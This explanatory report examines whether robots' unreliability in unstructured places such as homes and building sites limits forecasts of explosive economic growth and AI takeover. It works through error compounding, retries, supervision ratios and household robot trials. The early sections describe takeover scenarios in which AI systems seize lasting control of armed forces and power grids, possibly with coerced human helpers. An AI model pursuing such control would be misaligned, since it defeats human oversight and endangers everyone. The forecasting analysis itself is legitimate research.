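# Unstructured physical environments as a bottleneck in forecasts of AI takeover and explosive growth

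## The assumption that physical capability follows cognitive AI

In late 2026, AI systems do intellectual work that few people can match, while robots still fail at many household chores. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that AI has recently produced original proofs of long-open mathematical problems and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Yet no robot can reliably take a family's laundry through washing, drying, ironing and folding, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026).

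Athletic ability is no longer the obvious obstacle. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58. The fastest robot at the previous year's games took more than 20 seconds (Understanding AI, 2026). But a running track is more predictable than a shirt, which changes shape as soon as someone lifts one corner. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, thinks that people, himself included, are poor judges of progress in robotics (quoted in Understanding AI, 2026).

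Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, surveyed robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI and found that folding simple laundry and tidying a bedroom were the household tasks closest to real use. Robots could do parts of cleaning a kitchen or taking out the rubbish, but none did all of either job. Cooking was further off. Apart from specialised kitchen machines, no robot had made pasta or a salad, and people had peeled and cut the ingredients before one cooking robot's demonstrations.

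Many forecasts about advanced AI assume that once AI matches or exceeds human thinking, machines will soon be able to do most physical work as well. This assumption underlies forecasts of both explosive economic growth and AI takeover.

### What the forecasts predict

Explosive growth means economic output doubling in about a year or less, compared with decades now. Nobody can manufacture workers, so a country gains little by building more factories than it can staff. As a result, by Binder's figures, people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do the labour, output could go into building more robots, which would expand the workforce. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives this loop its name, and Binder estimates that physical output would then double roughly every year.

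The physical work that machines would have to take over in this forecast is mostly industrial: construction, machining, assembly, mining and building power supplies. Binder argues that whether machines can also replace doctors or babysitters does not affect how fast such an economy can grow, so the failures with laundry do not directly refute the forecast. They are still relevant because some industrial work happens in places that are more like a home than a production line. Construction sites, for example, change from day to day, and Rivière and Denain found that robots there mostly handle single steps such as bricklaying or surveying.

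AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over the world against human wishes. One example would be a group of AI systems that ran the armed forces and power grids and that no government could switch off. Forethought observes that many routes to takeover involve new physical infrastructure under AI control, so a faster build-up of robots and factories would, other things equal, allow an earlier takeover.

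How much physical work machines would have to do after an AI takeover depends on what happens to people. Computers wear out, and someone has to repair the power plants and mine the quartz for new chips. An AI that killed everyone would have to do all of this with machines. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls an AI that could maintain and expand itself with no humans left "self-sufficient". In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for AI to cause human extinction. If a takeover left people alive, robots would have to do less, because people could go on doing the work, willingly or under threat. Human labour could sustain explosive growth only for a short time, because the growth forecast needs physical labour to multiply and the number of people is roughly fixed.

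### Robots and who controls them

Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered object that can sense itself or its surroundings and act physically on the world. This definition includes self-driving cars and drones as well as humanoids, and it does not require AI. A typical factory arm repeats a programmed motion, welding the same joint on one car frame after another.

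Other robots are teleoperated, meaning that a person controls their movements from a distance, as when a surgeon operates through robotic instruments. In a video, teleoperation can look just like autonomy. The University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask* reports that the company 1X launched its Neo home robot in October 2025 as ready for consumers, but a person off to the side was steering it. Teleoperation also helps make robots autonomous, because engineers record the movements and train AI models on the recordings.

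The models that learn from such data are increasingly robot foundation models, large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then use or adapt to control robots on many tasks. *π0.5* (2025) describes one that Physical Intelligence trained on data from around 104 homes. Robots running it made beds and put clothes into laundry baskets in homes that were not in the training data, though often not at the first attempt.

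Transfer is the use of learned skills with objects, in places or on tasks that were absent from the training data. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, ran a demanding test of transfer in September 2026, sending its robots into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of the trials. This percentage measures whole-task success, the share of trials in which a robot completes every step, so a robot that put away twelve of thirteen toys failed. A trial also counted as a failure if it required an intervention for safety reasons, meaning that a human had to help, reset or take over from the robot.

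The homes in this test were new to the robots, as were the toys, towels and bedding in them. Figure had already trained them on the three chores elsewhere, as the Chinese news report 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* states. The 56% therefore measures transfer to new places and objects, and doesn't show how well the robots would do a chore that nobody had taught them.

### The argument in six premises

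The path from capable software to an economy, or a takeover, that runs on machine labour has six steps:

1. AI reaches human-level cognition.
2. An AI of that kind can control a body.
3. Adequate bodies exist, or are easy to build.
4. Competence carries over to places that nobody has prepared for robots.
5. Manufacturers can make robots in large numbers quickly.
6. Whatever work still needs people does not hold back the whole.

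Binder's essay has an argument for nearly all of these, and says least about unprepared places.

Binder defines "human-level cognition" as an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, including every job that a person could do remotely. Some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and Binder holds that mastering every remote job would also require real-time control and the ability to keep learning. He concludes that an AI with those skills has what it needs to operate machinery, so his definition comes close to implying that the AI can control a body.

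An AI could surpass people at mathematics, programming and AI research and still be clumsy with a gripper. Forethought expects roughly this order of events, because cognitive work, especially AI research, covers a smaller range of tasks, leaves far more recorded data, and avoids the friction of the physical world. Stanford University puts the largest robot datasets at about a million episodes (recorded attempts at a task), while language models train on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). These units are too different for the ratio to mean much, but robot data is scarce. Prior training on recordings of human behaviour may help overcome the shortage. Figure compared Helix 2.5, the model behind its 56% result, with a second model that had the same design and task data but lacked this prior training, and the second model scored 9%.

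Binder argues from the history of teleoperation that machines can do skilled work when a person controls them, so what they have lacked is a capable controller rather than a capable body. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery through machines. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* likewise blames a lack of physical intuition rather than a lack of hardware. Lee is unconvinced, pointing to the touch sensors in a human hand and to the gap between a prototype that runs for an hour or two on its battery and a human body that can work for decades. The teleoperation examples don't answer his second point, since people used those machines where nobody could go in person and high costs were acceptable.

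Robotics companies themselves see transfer as the main difficulty. Physical Intelligence describes generalisation, meaning performing correctly in a new setting or with new objects, as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), calls it the field's "holy grail". The hard cases are unstructured environments, meaning places not arranged for the machine. Rivière and Denain also name transfer as the main bottleneck, and advise readers not to assume it unless a demonstration explicitly shows it.

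Forecasters disagree about how many years it would take to mass-produce capable robots. Forethought points out that developers can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as they have trained it, whereas even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce by the million. Binder expects production to go from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years of human-level AI, because investors would put a lot of money into an industry much like car-making. Lee allows 10 to 20 years between a fully capable prototype and 100 million or a billion affordable robots, based on the slow spread of self-driving cars and pavement delivery robots.

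The residual human share is the fraction of the physical labour in a process that still needs people after automation. If robots do nineteen hours of a twenty-hour job, the share is 5%. Binder thinks a share of that size matters little at first, because workers released from the other tasks can move to the remaining one, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. Lee stresses the location of the remaining tasks, because if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

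Other changes can sometimes compensate for a weakness in one premise. Firms can rebuild workplaces so that robots face fewer unexpected situations, and Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs. AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work by following an AI's step-by-step instructions, could also substitute for robots for a while. For example, an AI could tell a warehouse worker with a camera and an earpiece what to pick up next.

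### Delaying, slowing and preventing

Someone who calls physical work a bottleneck may mean that it delays the outcome, that it slows the outcome once begun, or that it prevents it. Writers often run these claims together, and simple arithmetic shows how far apart they are. Suppose that automated growth begins after a wait of $D$ years and then doubles output every $T$ years. From that point on, output in year $t$ is

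$$Y(t) = Y_0 \cdot 2^{(t-D)/T}$$

where $Y_0$ is output when the growth begins. With no wait and a doubling time of one year, output rises about a thousandfold in ten years. A five-year wait moves that point to year fifteen. A doubling time of two years moves it to year twenty. The wait costs five years however far growth runs, whereas the cost of slower doubling mounts with every doubling. Prevention requires a ceiling. If people must always do 5% of the labour, and neither their number nor their productivity rises, output stops at about twenty times its starting level, after four or five doublings.

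The effect on growth depends on which premise fails. If AI cannot yet control bodies, or adequate bodies do not exist, growth is delayed. Slow factories and robots that break down every week lengthen the doubling time. If the remaining share of work that needs humans never shrinks, growth is capped. Poor transfer is harder to classify, because robots that work only in prepared surroundings can start the growth but still leave a large share of the work elsewhere to humans.

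Binder argues that the time firms need to adopt the technology would at worst postpone the explosion, and that a few years' delay is small beside the uncertainty over whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Forethought accepts that growth in physical capability could both come later and proceed more slowly than progress in AI itself. It estimates that the computation per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double.

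Cotra and Lee differ along the same lines over self-sufficient AI. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee expects a longer delay, with a median of 50 years, and gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Even if AI never became self-sufficient, that would rule out only the outcomes in which it needs no people at all. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI systems running. She points out that if the number fell to a few thousand, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough for a takeover.

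## What makes an environment unstructured, and what it does to reliability

The number of people an automated economy would still need depends on how often its machines fail and how much human work each failure creates. Both vary enormously from place to place. A welding arm in a car plant can make thousands of welds without help, while a robot in a kitchen may need a person's help before it finishes washing the dishes.

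### Structure as a matter of degree

The objects, layout and conditions of an unstructured environment vary in ways that nobody can list in advance. According to *How Can Robots Succeed in Unstructured Environments?*, a robot there has only partial knowledge of its surroundings, can't detect every change to the objects around it, and can't assume that its own actions worked. A cup is hidden when someone shuts the cupboard, and a lemon looks like a tennis ball from some angles. But control over an environment is a matter of degree, and even untidy human places have regularities that a robot can use. For example, most mugs have handles, and buildings are divided into rooms and corridors.

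Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) tried to express the difficulty of an environment as one number in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, written for the US standards agency NIST. They divided the number of moves open to a robot by the number that would work. In a flat, empty field every move works, so the ratio is 1. A railway and a tunnel through rubble also score 1, although the tunnel may be far harder to get through. The framework therefore adds further measures, such as clearance, how fast conditions change, how much the robot can observe, and whether it can stay in radio contact.

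For physical work, six dimensions cover most of what matters: the variety of objects, the stability of the layout, the contact forces, visibility, how well someone can undo an error, and the distance from help. The entries below are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Place and task | Variety of objects | Layout | Contact forces | Visibility | Undoing errors | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
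| Car plant, welding | Very low | Fixed | Known in advance | Good | Stop the line, scrap the part | Minutes away |
| Warehouse, picking goods | High | Fixed | Light but varied | Good, except in full bins | Usually easy: pick again | Minutes away |
| Home, chores | High | Changes daily | Varied: cloth, glass, hinges | Cupboards and piles hide things | Easy for a towel, impossible for a glass | A resident, if anyone is in |
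| Building site, construction | Fairly high | Changes daily | Often heavy | Dust and weather | Hard once concrete sets | Workers nearby |
| Seabed, filming a pipeline | Low | Changes slowly | Almost none | Often poor | Easy: turn round and film again | Hours away by ship |
| Collapsed building, searching | Very high | May shift underfoot | Large and unpredictable | Dark and dusty | Hard: the robot gets stuck | Near, but often unable to reach it |

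Warehouses are the most informative case because they contain a wide variety of objects but are easy for robots in most other ways. Rivière and Denain's survey for Epoch AI found that warehouse robots reliably handle thousands of types of object. Amazon's Vulcan arm, for instance, picks up both books and bags of sweets, but it works in a zone without people, barely moves from its spot, and calls a person when it can't handle an item. So variety of objects alone doesn't keep robots out. A home combines that variety with a layout that changes daily, and even the same appliance can pose quite different problems, as loading a nearly full dishwasher is a different task from loading an empty one.

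Adding up the six ratings would be a mistake, because one bad rating can outweigh the other five. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about scores for a robot's abilities, where weak perception can rule out a complex mission however high the other scores are. The dimensions also interact, so ground such as clay may be easy to drive over when dry but difficult after rain.

A collapsed building is difficult for robots in nearly every respect, and radiation can make it worse. Sayed (2022) estimates in *Modular Robots for Enabling Operations in Unstructured Extreme Environments* that most robots would last between 0.2 and 1.9 hours in the damaged Fukushima reactor buildings, and would probably spend most of that time navigating and mapping.

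### Why a seabed can be easier than a kitchen

Robots already survey the seabed commercially, at depths where a person would need a submarine, yet none can clean a whole kitchen. The task explains this more than the place does. Epoch AI notes that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Vehicles that only travel and film also don't have to manage contact forces, so they are easier to train in simulation. Scientific American points out that simulators are weakest on the details that matter in a kitchen, such as friction and soft materials.

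A robot's reliability depends heavily on how much positioning error the job tolerates. Suppose the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres. If the job tolerates 10 centimetres either way, the robot will practically never fail for this reason. If it tolerates only 1 centimetre, the robot will fail about once in 22 attempts. Halving the standard deviation to 2.5 millimetres would cut this to about once in 16,000, which is a reason to think manipulation could improve quite suddenly. Real errors don't fit a bell curve this neatly, though. A robot that mistakes a reflection for the rim of a glass will miss by centimetres however steady its arm is.

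Reliability also depends on how much time a robot has to correct a mistake. An underwater vehicle that drifts off course can steer back, but a robot can't save a glass it has already knocked off the worktop. Having time to correct mistakes also let NASA's Ingenuity helicopter make 72 flights on Mars, where nobody could have picked it up if it fell.

Whether an environment is unstructured depends on the task as well as the place. The seabed is no longer an easier place for a robot to work once it has to turn a corroded valve, and a kitchen is not hard for a robot that only vacuums the floor. A forecast that counts the mines or building sites where robots already drive around will therefore overestimate how much of the work there they could do.

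### How errors build up

Most useful jobs consist of many steps, and whole-task success requires all of them. If a task has $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$, and the outcome of one step has no effect on the others, then

$$P(\text{whole task}) = p^n$$

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task only 61% of the time, since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a real task of about this length. A humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen in four minutes and 61 actions, with no human help. If a robot could not recover from errors, finishing such a chore nine times in ten would require a success rate of $0.9^{1/61}$, or about 99.83%, on each action, which is one failure in roughly 580 actions. At 99% per action it would finish the chore 54% of the time, and at 95% about once in 23 attempts. One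 recorded success is compatible with any of these rates, so although the film is evidence that the robot can do the chore, it is hardly any evidence of how reliably.

A chore with twice as many steps needs half the failure rate per step to have the same overall success rate. People can recover from mistakes along the way, for example by picking up a dropped fork. The formula makes long physical jobs look almost hopeless if it is read without allowing for such recovery.

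### Detecting a failure and trying again

Suppose a robot notices every failed step and can attempt each step up to three times. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the step succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^3$. *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) gives this formula for a robot that retries its actions in this way. A step that works 90% of the time on a single attempt then succeeds 99.9% of the time. Over 50 steps, retrying raises whole-task success from about 0.5% to 95% without any improvement in the robot's underlying skill.

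Failures are harder to detect in physical work than in software. When a computer program finishes, the operating system reports whether it succeeded, and an AI that writes code can run a test and read the error message. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, point out that physical work offers nothing comparable. After a gripper closes, it may be holding the cup, only the rim of the cup, or nothing, and some other system has to determine which.

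They derive what happens when that judgement is itself unreliable. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the evaluator, the system that checks each attempt, judges it correctly. The robot tries again whenever the evaluator reports a failure, rightly or wrongly, which happens with probability

$$r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha$$

With up to $k$ attempts, the chance that the step really succeeds and the robot moves on is

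$$p^* = p\,\alpha\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}$$

Wang and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf vision-language model as the evaluator on 90 moments from three kinds of robot at work, and it judged 93.3% of them correctly. Using the formula with $\alpha = 0.93$, they calculate that a five-step task succeeds 91% of the time if each attempt at a step has an 80% chance of success and the robot can try each step up to five times, compared with 33% if it gets only one attempt per step.

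The same figures are much less encouraging for a long chore. Each step now succeeds about 98% of the time, so a 61-step task succeeds about 30% of the time. Unlimited retries would raise this only to 32%, because most of the remaining failures are ones the evaluator mistook for successes. In the test, the evaluator sometimes accepted failed or unfinished work but never rejected a finished job. *From Dialogue to Execution* explains that rejecting a finished step wastes a few retries at most, whereas accepting a failed one sends the robot on to steps that depend on it, with no limit to the consequences. The robot in that work therefore treats doubtful cases as failures.

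Better cognitive AI should help directly here. Judging from a picture whether a bottle is in the basket is a problem of perception and reasoning, so progress on it does not depend on better robot hands.

### When failures are not independent

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. A robot that pulls on a door that has to be pushed will fail the second time for the same reason as the first.

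*Remember What Changes the Odds* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task with $N$ parts, each requiring one of two strategies, where the robot's best guess for each part is right with probability $\rho$. If a failed attempt leaves no trace in what the robot perceives or remembers, a robot that always responds to the same input in the same way will keep repeating its wrong guess. The paper proves that such a robot's chance of completing the task cannot exceed $\rho^N$, however many times it retries. With ten parts and a guess that is right 80% of the time, that limit is about 11%. In a simulated ten-part task, a robot succeeded 88% of the time when it kept a record of failed strategies and 1.7% of the time when it didn't.

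A first error can also make the next one more likely. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winning entry in a contest for household robots, describes how small errors carry a robot into situations absent from its training data. That data consisted only of successful demonstrations, so the robot has never seen how to recover. Skills that are reliable on their own can also fail in combination, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), because one step may make a later step impossible. For instance, a robot may grasp a mug securely by the handle and then be unable to hang it on a hook.

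Robots also fail by stopping early. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) examined 231 failed attempts in simulation and found that in 79% of them the AI stopped with time left because it had run out of planning turns, given up, or wrongly declared success.

Dependence can also help the robot. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns software agents, treats $p^n$ as a baseline that real results can beat or fall well short of. If a robot never fails in nine of ten kitchens, and each step succeeds 90% of the time in the tenth, the average step succeeds 99% of the time. But the robot completes a 50-step task in 90% of cases, rather than the 61% expected if steps were independent. All its failures occur in the tenth kitchen, where a second identical robot would almost certainly fail too.

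### The human labour that remains

When a robot has used up its retries, somebody has to step in. Let $q$ be the share of tasks that end this way, $h$ the minutes of human work that each failure costs, and $\tau$ the minutes a robot takes per task. A failure occurs on average every $\tau/q$ minutes of robot work, so

$$\text{robots per person} = \frac{\tau}{qh}$$

If a robot succeeds at 99% of one-minute tasks, it fails about every 100 minutes. If each failure takes a person five minutes to fix, one person can serve about 20 robots. At 99.9% reliability, one person can serve about 200, which reduces the number of attendants by nine-tenths, even though the improvement looks negligible in a demonstration.

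This is a version of a formula that Olsen and Wood proposed in *Fan-out* for people controlling several robots. Their formula divides the time a robot works usefully after an instruction by the time the person spends on the robot. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* adds the time the robot spends being helped to its working time, which would make the answer here 21.

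To get from robots to labour saved, one more quantity is necessary: $t$, the minutes a person would need to do the task by hand. The residual human share is then

$$s = \frac{qh}{t}$$

If a person is as fast as the robot, the residual human share of the labour is 5% at 99% reliability and 0.5% at 99.9%. But Epoch AI found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. If a person can do the robot's one-minute task in 15 seconds, 20 robots with one attendant do the work of only five people, and the residual human share at 99% reliability rises from 5% to 20%.

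The number of robots per person can therefore be misleading. If an owner slowed all 20 robots to a quarter of their speed, each would fail only once every 400 minutes, and one person could look after 80 of them. Those 80 would do the same amount of work as the original 20. A slow robot that runs for 20 hours a day may match a worker's daily output, but each task still needs the same amount of human help on average.

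Suppose that robots complete the dishwasher chore nine times in ten, that each failure takes someone five minutes to put right, and that a person would need three minutes for the whole job. One attendant could serve eight robots, which would do the work of six people, leaving a residual human share of 17%. If the robots failed six times in ten, the attendant would spend as long on rescues as on doing the chore alone. Failures matter much less on long jobs. If robots failed at four in ten chores that would take a person half an hour, the human share would be only 7%, provided that each rescue still took five minutes and didn't mean starting again.

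Real operations give some idea of how much human attention these machines need. *FleetScape* (2026) estimated from pilot studies that each inspection drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and that one person could handle about ten drones. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 driverless cars, or one for every 43. With more than 400,000 rides a week, this is less than two minutes of duty time per ride. However, the figure counts only agents who answer requests from cars as they navigate, not the staff who clean the cars or fetch them when they break down.

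### Queues, travel and damage

The calculation above assumes that help begins at once, but an attendant responsible for 20 robots would often be busy with one when another stopped. The standard model for estimating the delay is the *Machine-repairmen problem*, in which machines fail at random and wait for repair. Suppose one attendant looks after 20 robots, with an average of 100 minutes between failures and five minutes per repair, and both times vary randomly as the basic model assumes. On average, about 17 robots are then working, and a stopped robot waits about 14 minutes before the attendant gets to it. Larger teams of attendants reduce the wait because they rarely all have a queue at once, but they help less when a single cause stops many machines together. Daw and Hampshire (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied this staffing problem for driverless vehicles, whose requests for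 help can arrive in batches.

Supervising robots takes human attention in ways that are easy to miss. Olsen and Wood divide the time a person spends on a robot into four parts: watching the fleet and choosing which robot to help, remembering what it was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. Choosing and remembering take longer as the fleet grows. Their advance measurements of how long simulated robots could run alone were much too optimistic, partly because users didn't trust the robots and intervened early.

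Distance from help hardly matters in a warehouse, but elsewhere travel can take up most of the time an attendant spends on each failure. If the attendant must drive half an hour each way to make a five-minute repair, each failure takes 65 minutes of the attendant's time. One person can then serve one or two robots at 99% reliability and about 15 at 99.9%. Remote control avoids the journey if the robot can still move and has a connection, but not if it has fallen down a stairwell.

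Damage has a similar effect. If one failure in 50 breaks something that takes four hours to repair, the average failure takes up nearly five more minutes of people's time, which roughly halves the number of robots per person in the original example. Failures that nobody notices are harder to account for, because $q$ doesn't include them until their effects appear, as when a badly fitted pipe starts to leak. Engineers can lower $q$ by training robots on recordings of their failures. Each halving of the failure rate halves the work of rescuing robots, though routine servicing would still take people the same amount of time.

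## Tests of robot manipulation in unfamiliar places

One attendant can look after 20 robots or barely one, depending on how often the robots fail. Nobody can calculate the failure rate in advance for a place where a robot has never worked, so it has to be measured in tests. The results depend on what the testers count as a success and how unfamiliar the place really is.

### What a success rate counts

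Many tests take place in simulators, which are computer models of a robot and its surroundings. Researchers can run thousands of simulated trials and give every competing system the same starting scene, which is hardly possible with real towels. However, simulators only approximate cloth and friction. Systems also usually train on demonstrations from the same simulator used to test them, so a high score may mostly reflect how closely the test resembled the training. Tests on physical robots use real cloth, but each trial takes minutes and someone has to reset the room afterwards, so a published percentage may rest on as few as 15 attempts.

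Partial credit can greatly raise a robot's score. Suppose a robot has to put 14 toys in a basket and has a 94% chance of success with each one. It scores 94% if testers give credit for each toy, but about 42% if they count only whole-task success. Engineers have good reason to record partial progress, because it lets them see small improvements, but whole-task success matters more to a user who has to pick up whatever the robot missed.

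Companies often call their results "zero-shot", meaning that the robot had no training on whatever was new in the test. The new element may be a house, a towel, a chore or a type of robot, and success with a new towel is weak evidence that a robot can do a new chore.

### Thirty rented homes

Figure tested Helix 2.5 on familiar chores in new homes with new objects. The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, according to 极客公园's Chinese news report *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). In 140 trials of each chore, they made the bed 94 times (67%), folded the towels 87 times (62%) and tidied the living room 56 times (40%).

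Depending on the chore, a robot passed by putting away all 13 to 15 toys, folding four towels and placing them in a basket, or leaving the bed flat with the pillows and the quilt's corners in its top third. Running out of time counted as a failure. Every trial began from a different arrangement, and an AI model and human reviewers checked beforehand that none of the objects had appeared in the training data for the chores, as 腾讯科技 reports. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind, which normally means that the scorers don't know which model is controlling the robot.

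The low score for tidying partly reflects the length of the job. If the robot's attempts were independent, a 40% chance of putting away about 14 toys would imply a 94% success rate per toy, while 62% for four towels would imply 89% per towel. By this estimate, toys were easier to handle than towels, even though the living room was the hardest chore. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, a post about an earlier model, mentions other difficulties with living rooms, including unpredictably scattered objects, narrow paths between the furniture, and soft items that move when the robot touches them.

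With 420 independent trials, the margin of error on the 56% would be about five percentage points either way. But the robots did an average of 14 trials in each home, and trials in the same home share its lighting and furniture. If there are $m$ trials per home and the results within a home have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance is larger by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 14 trials and a correlation of only 0.1, the margin grows to about seven points. The wider margin barely affects the comparison with the model that was not pretrained on human behaviour, which completed 9%.

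It is harder to judge how typical the homes were. 极客公园's reporter thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. Adcock, Figure's chief executive, posted four hours of footage, and 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes some of it. A person hands the robot its basket, and the robot takes more than five minutes to fold four towels. When it fails to grasp the last object on the living-room floor, it changes its angle and tries again.

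腾讯科技 also describes a comparison with the previous model, Helix 02, which Figure trained on data from the place where it was tested. Helix 2.5 achieved a similar success rate with half as much data about the task, then extended the behaviour to the 30 new homes. If a robot trained in the building did no better, many of the failures in the 30 homes may have come from the difficulty of the chores rather than the unfamiliarity of the homes. The models differ in other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

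Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and now develops humanoid robots, interpreted the results differently. He argued that they prove robots can't generalise if they learn by imitating demonstrations, because a system that generalises works every time in a new place. His definition combines transfer with reliability. The Helix 02 comparison is a reason to separate the two, because a robot can be equally unreliable in familiar and unfamiliar places.

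### One chore, done reliably

Tony Zhao, chief executive of Figure's Californian rival Sunday Robotics, pointed out that Figure's robots had failed in nearly half the trials, and said that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation. His own start-up has concentrated on folding clothes. In July 2026 it announced that its wheeled robot Memo could do this in unfamiliar homes with a success rate above 99%, including with garments it had not specifically trained on, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). 极客公园 gives the count as 778 successes in 785 autonomous attempts.

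Sunday counted each garment as one attempt, while each Figure trial involved four towels and a basket. At 99.1% per garment, Memo would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, so the difference in counting explains only a small part of the gap between Sunday's result and Figure's 62%. Figure's humanoids also had to control a whole walking body.

Sunday then let customers try the robot. 周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that during the autumn Memo did 121 folding jobs in 20 homes that were new to it, handling 1,860 garments without a hardware failure. It needed no remote steering for 99.8% of its working time, and the average intervention lasted less than three minutes. The households came from a waiting list, so they were presumably keen to see it succeed.

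The 99.8% is the share of time the robots worked without a person steering them. That matters for staffing, but it doesn't measure how many garments they folded properly or how often people intervened. If each garment took two minutes, the robots worked for 62 hours, and people steered them for about seven and a half minutes of that, in three or more interventions. That would be impressive for 121 jobs in strangers' homes. The average job had about 15 garments, and if Memo still folded 99.1% of them correctly, roughly one job in eight would have included at least one incorrectly folded garment.

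For comparison, the French company Gobano Robotics reports a 99.5% success rate for a robot that folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours without human help (Nikitas (2026), *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*). Towels are simpler than a family's mixed washing, and the companies may define success differently. Even so, the failure rates were 0.5% in the laundry and 0.9% in unfamiliar homes, so a robot doing one well-practised job may be almost as reliable in a building it doesn't know.

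### New chores and new robots

Physical Intelligence has tried to make one model do many jobs. In 2025, it found which kinds of training data helped its π0.5 model with transfer by training several versions, each without some of the data, and testing them both in conditions like those in training and in unfamiliar ones.

In familiar conditions, the full model succeeded 83% of the time. Success fell to 82% without web data, such as captioned images and questions about them, and to 57% without the recordings that other robots had made in many different homes. In unfamiliar conditions, the full model followed its instructions 94% of the time, compared with 80% without web data and 33% without the recordings from other homes. Testing only in familiar conditions would have shown almost no benefit from the web data.

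In *π0.7*, which describes the company's later model, Ai, Amin and colleagues write that earlier robot foundation models could not do new tasks and often struggled even with instructions from their own training unless engineers fine-tuned them for the particular task. *RDT2*, which describes a model trained on more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations that people recorded with a handheld device, similarly says that earlier models were tied to particular settings and hardware.

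π0.7 learns from bad performances as well as good ones. Ordinarily, a model that trains on a mixture of skilled and clumsy demonstrations learns to do something in between. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. In use, the robot receives a request for a fast, high-quality performance along with the instruction. A separate image-generating model can also give it a picture of how the scene should look a few moments later, which conveys details that are hard to put into words, such as how to hold a fridge door.

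Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 can make coffee with an espresso machine, peel vegetables and take out a bin bag without extra training for those tasks, and that it follows open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. It also folded a T-shirt on a type of robot that had no laundry in its training data, matching skilled human operators who were using that robot to fold a T-shirt for the first time. This is good evidence that skills can transfer between types of robot, but matching people's first attempts on an unfamiliar machine is a fairly low standard for a commercial laundry.

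Physical Intelligence's example of a new task is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. A person first coached the robot through the job, one spoken step at a time. The company then used the coaching to train a higher-level model that gives the instructions itself, so the robot could work alone. Coaching takes much less work than collecting thousands of demonstrations, but it means that a human supplied the plan for the new task and the robot supplied the movements.

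### Randomised scenes in simulation

Researchers can use simulators to change a robot's surroundings while keeping the task the same. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a comparatively small robot model from Microsoft Research Asia and its partners, and compares it with many others on several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

One of these is RoboTwin 2.0, which tests two-armed manipulation in clean scenes and in randomised ones, which vary in features such as clutter, lighting and background. In one setting, developers fine-tune a model on 50 clean-scene demonstrations per task, and in the other they add 500 demonstrations in randomised scenes. The table gives success rates in per cent for seven of the models.

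| Model | Clean training, clean scenes | Clean training, randomised scenes | Mixed training, randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 77.8 | 1.9 | 91.8 |
| AHA-WAM | 64.3 | 3.2 | 92.2 |
| ABot-M0 | 70.7 | 36.0 | 85.1 |
| π0.5 | 73.1 | 47.9 | 76.8 |
| OpenWAM-α | 89.4 | 48.7 | 93.5 |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 84.7 | 69.4 | 94.0 |
| CogACT2 | 90.4 | 74.0 | 94.8 |

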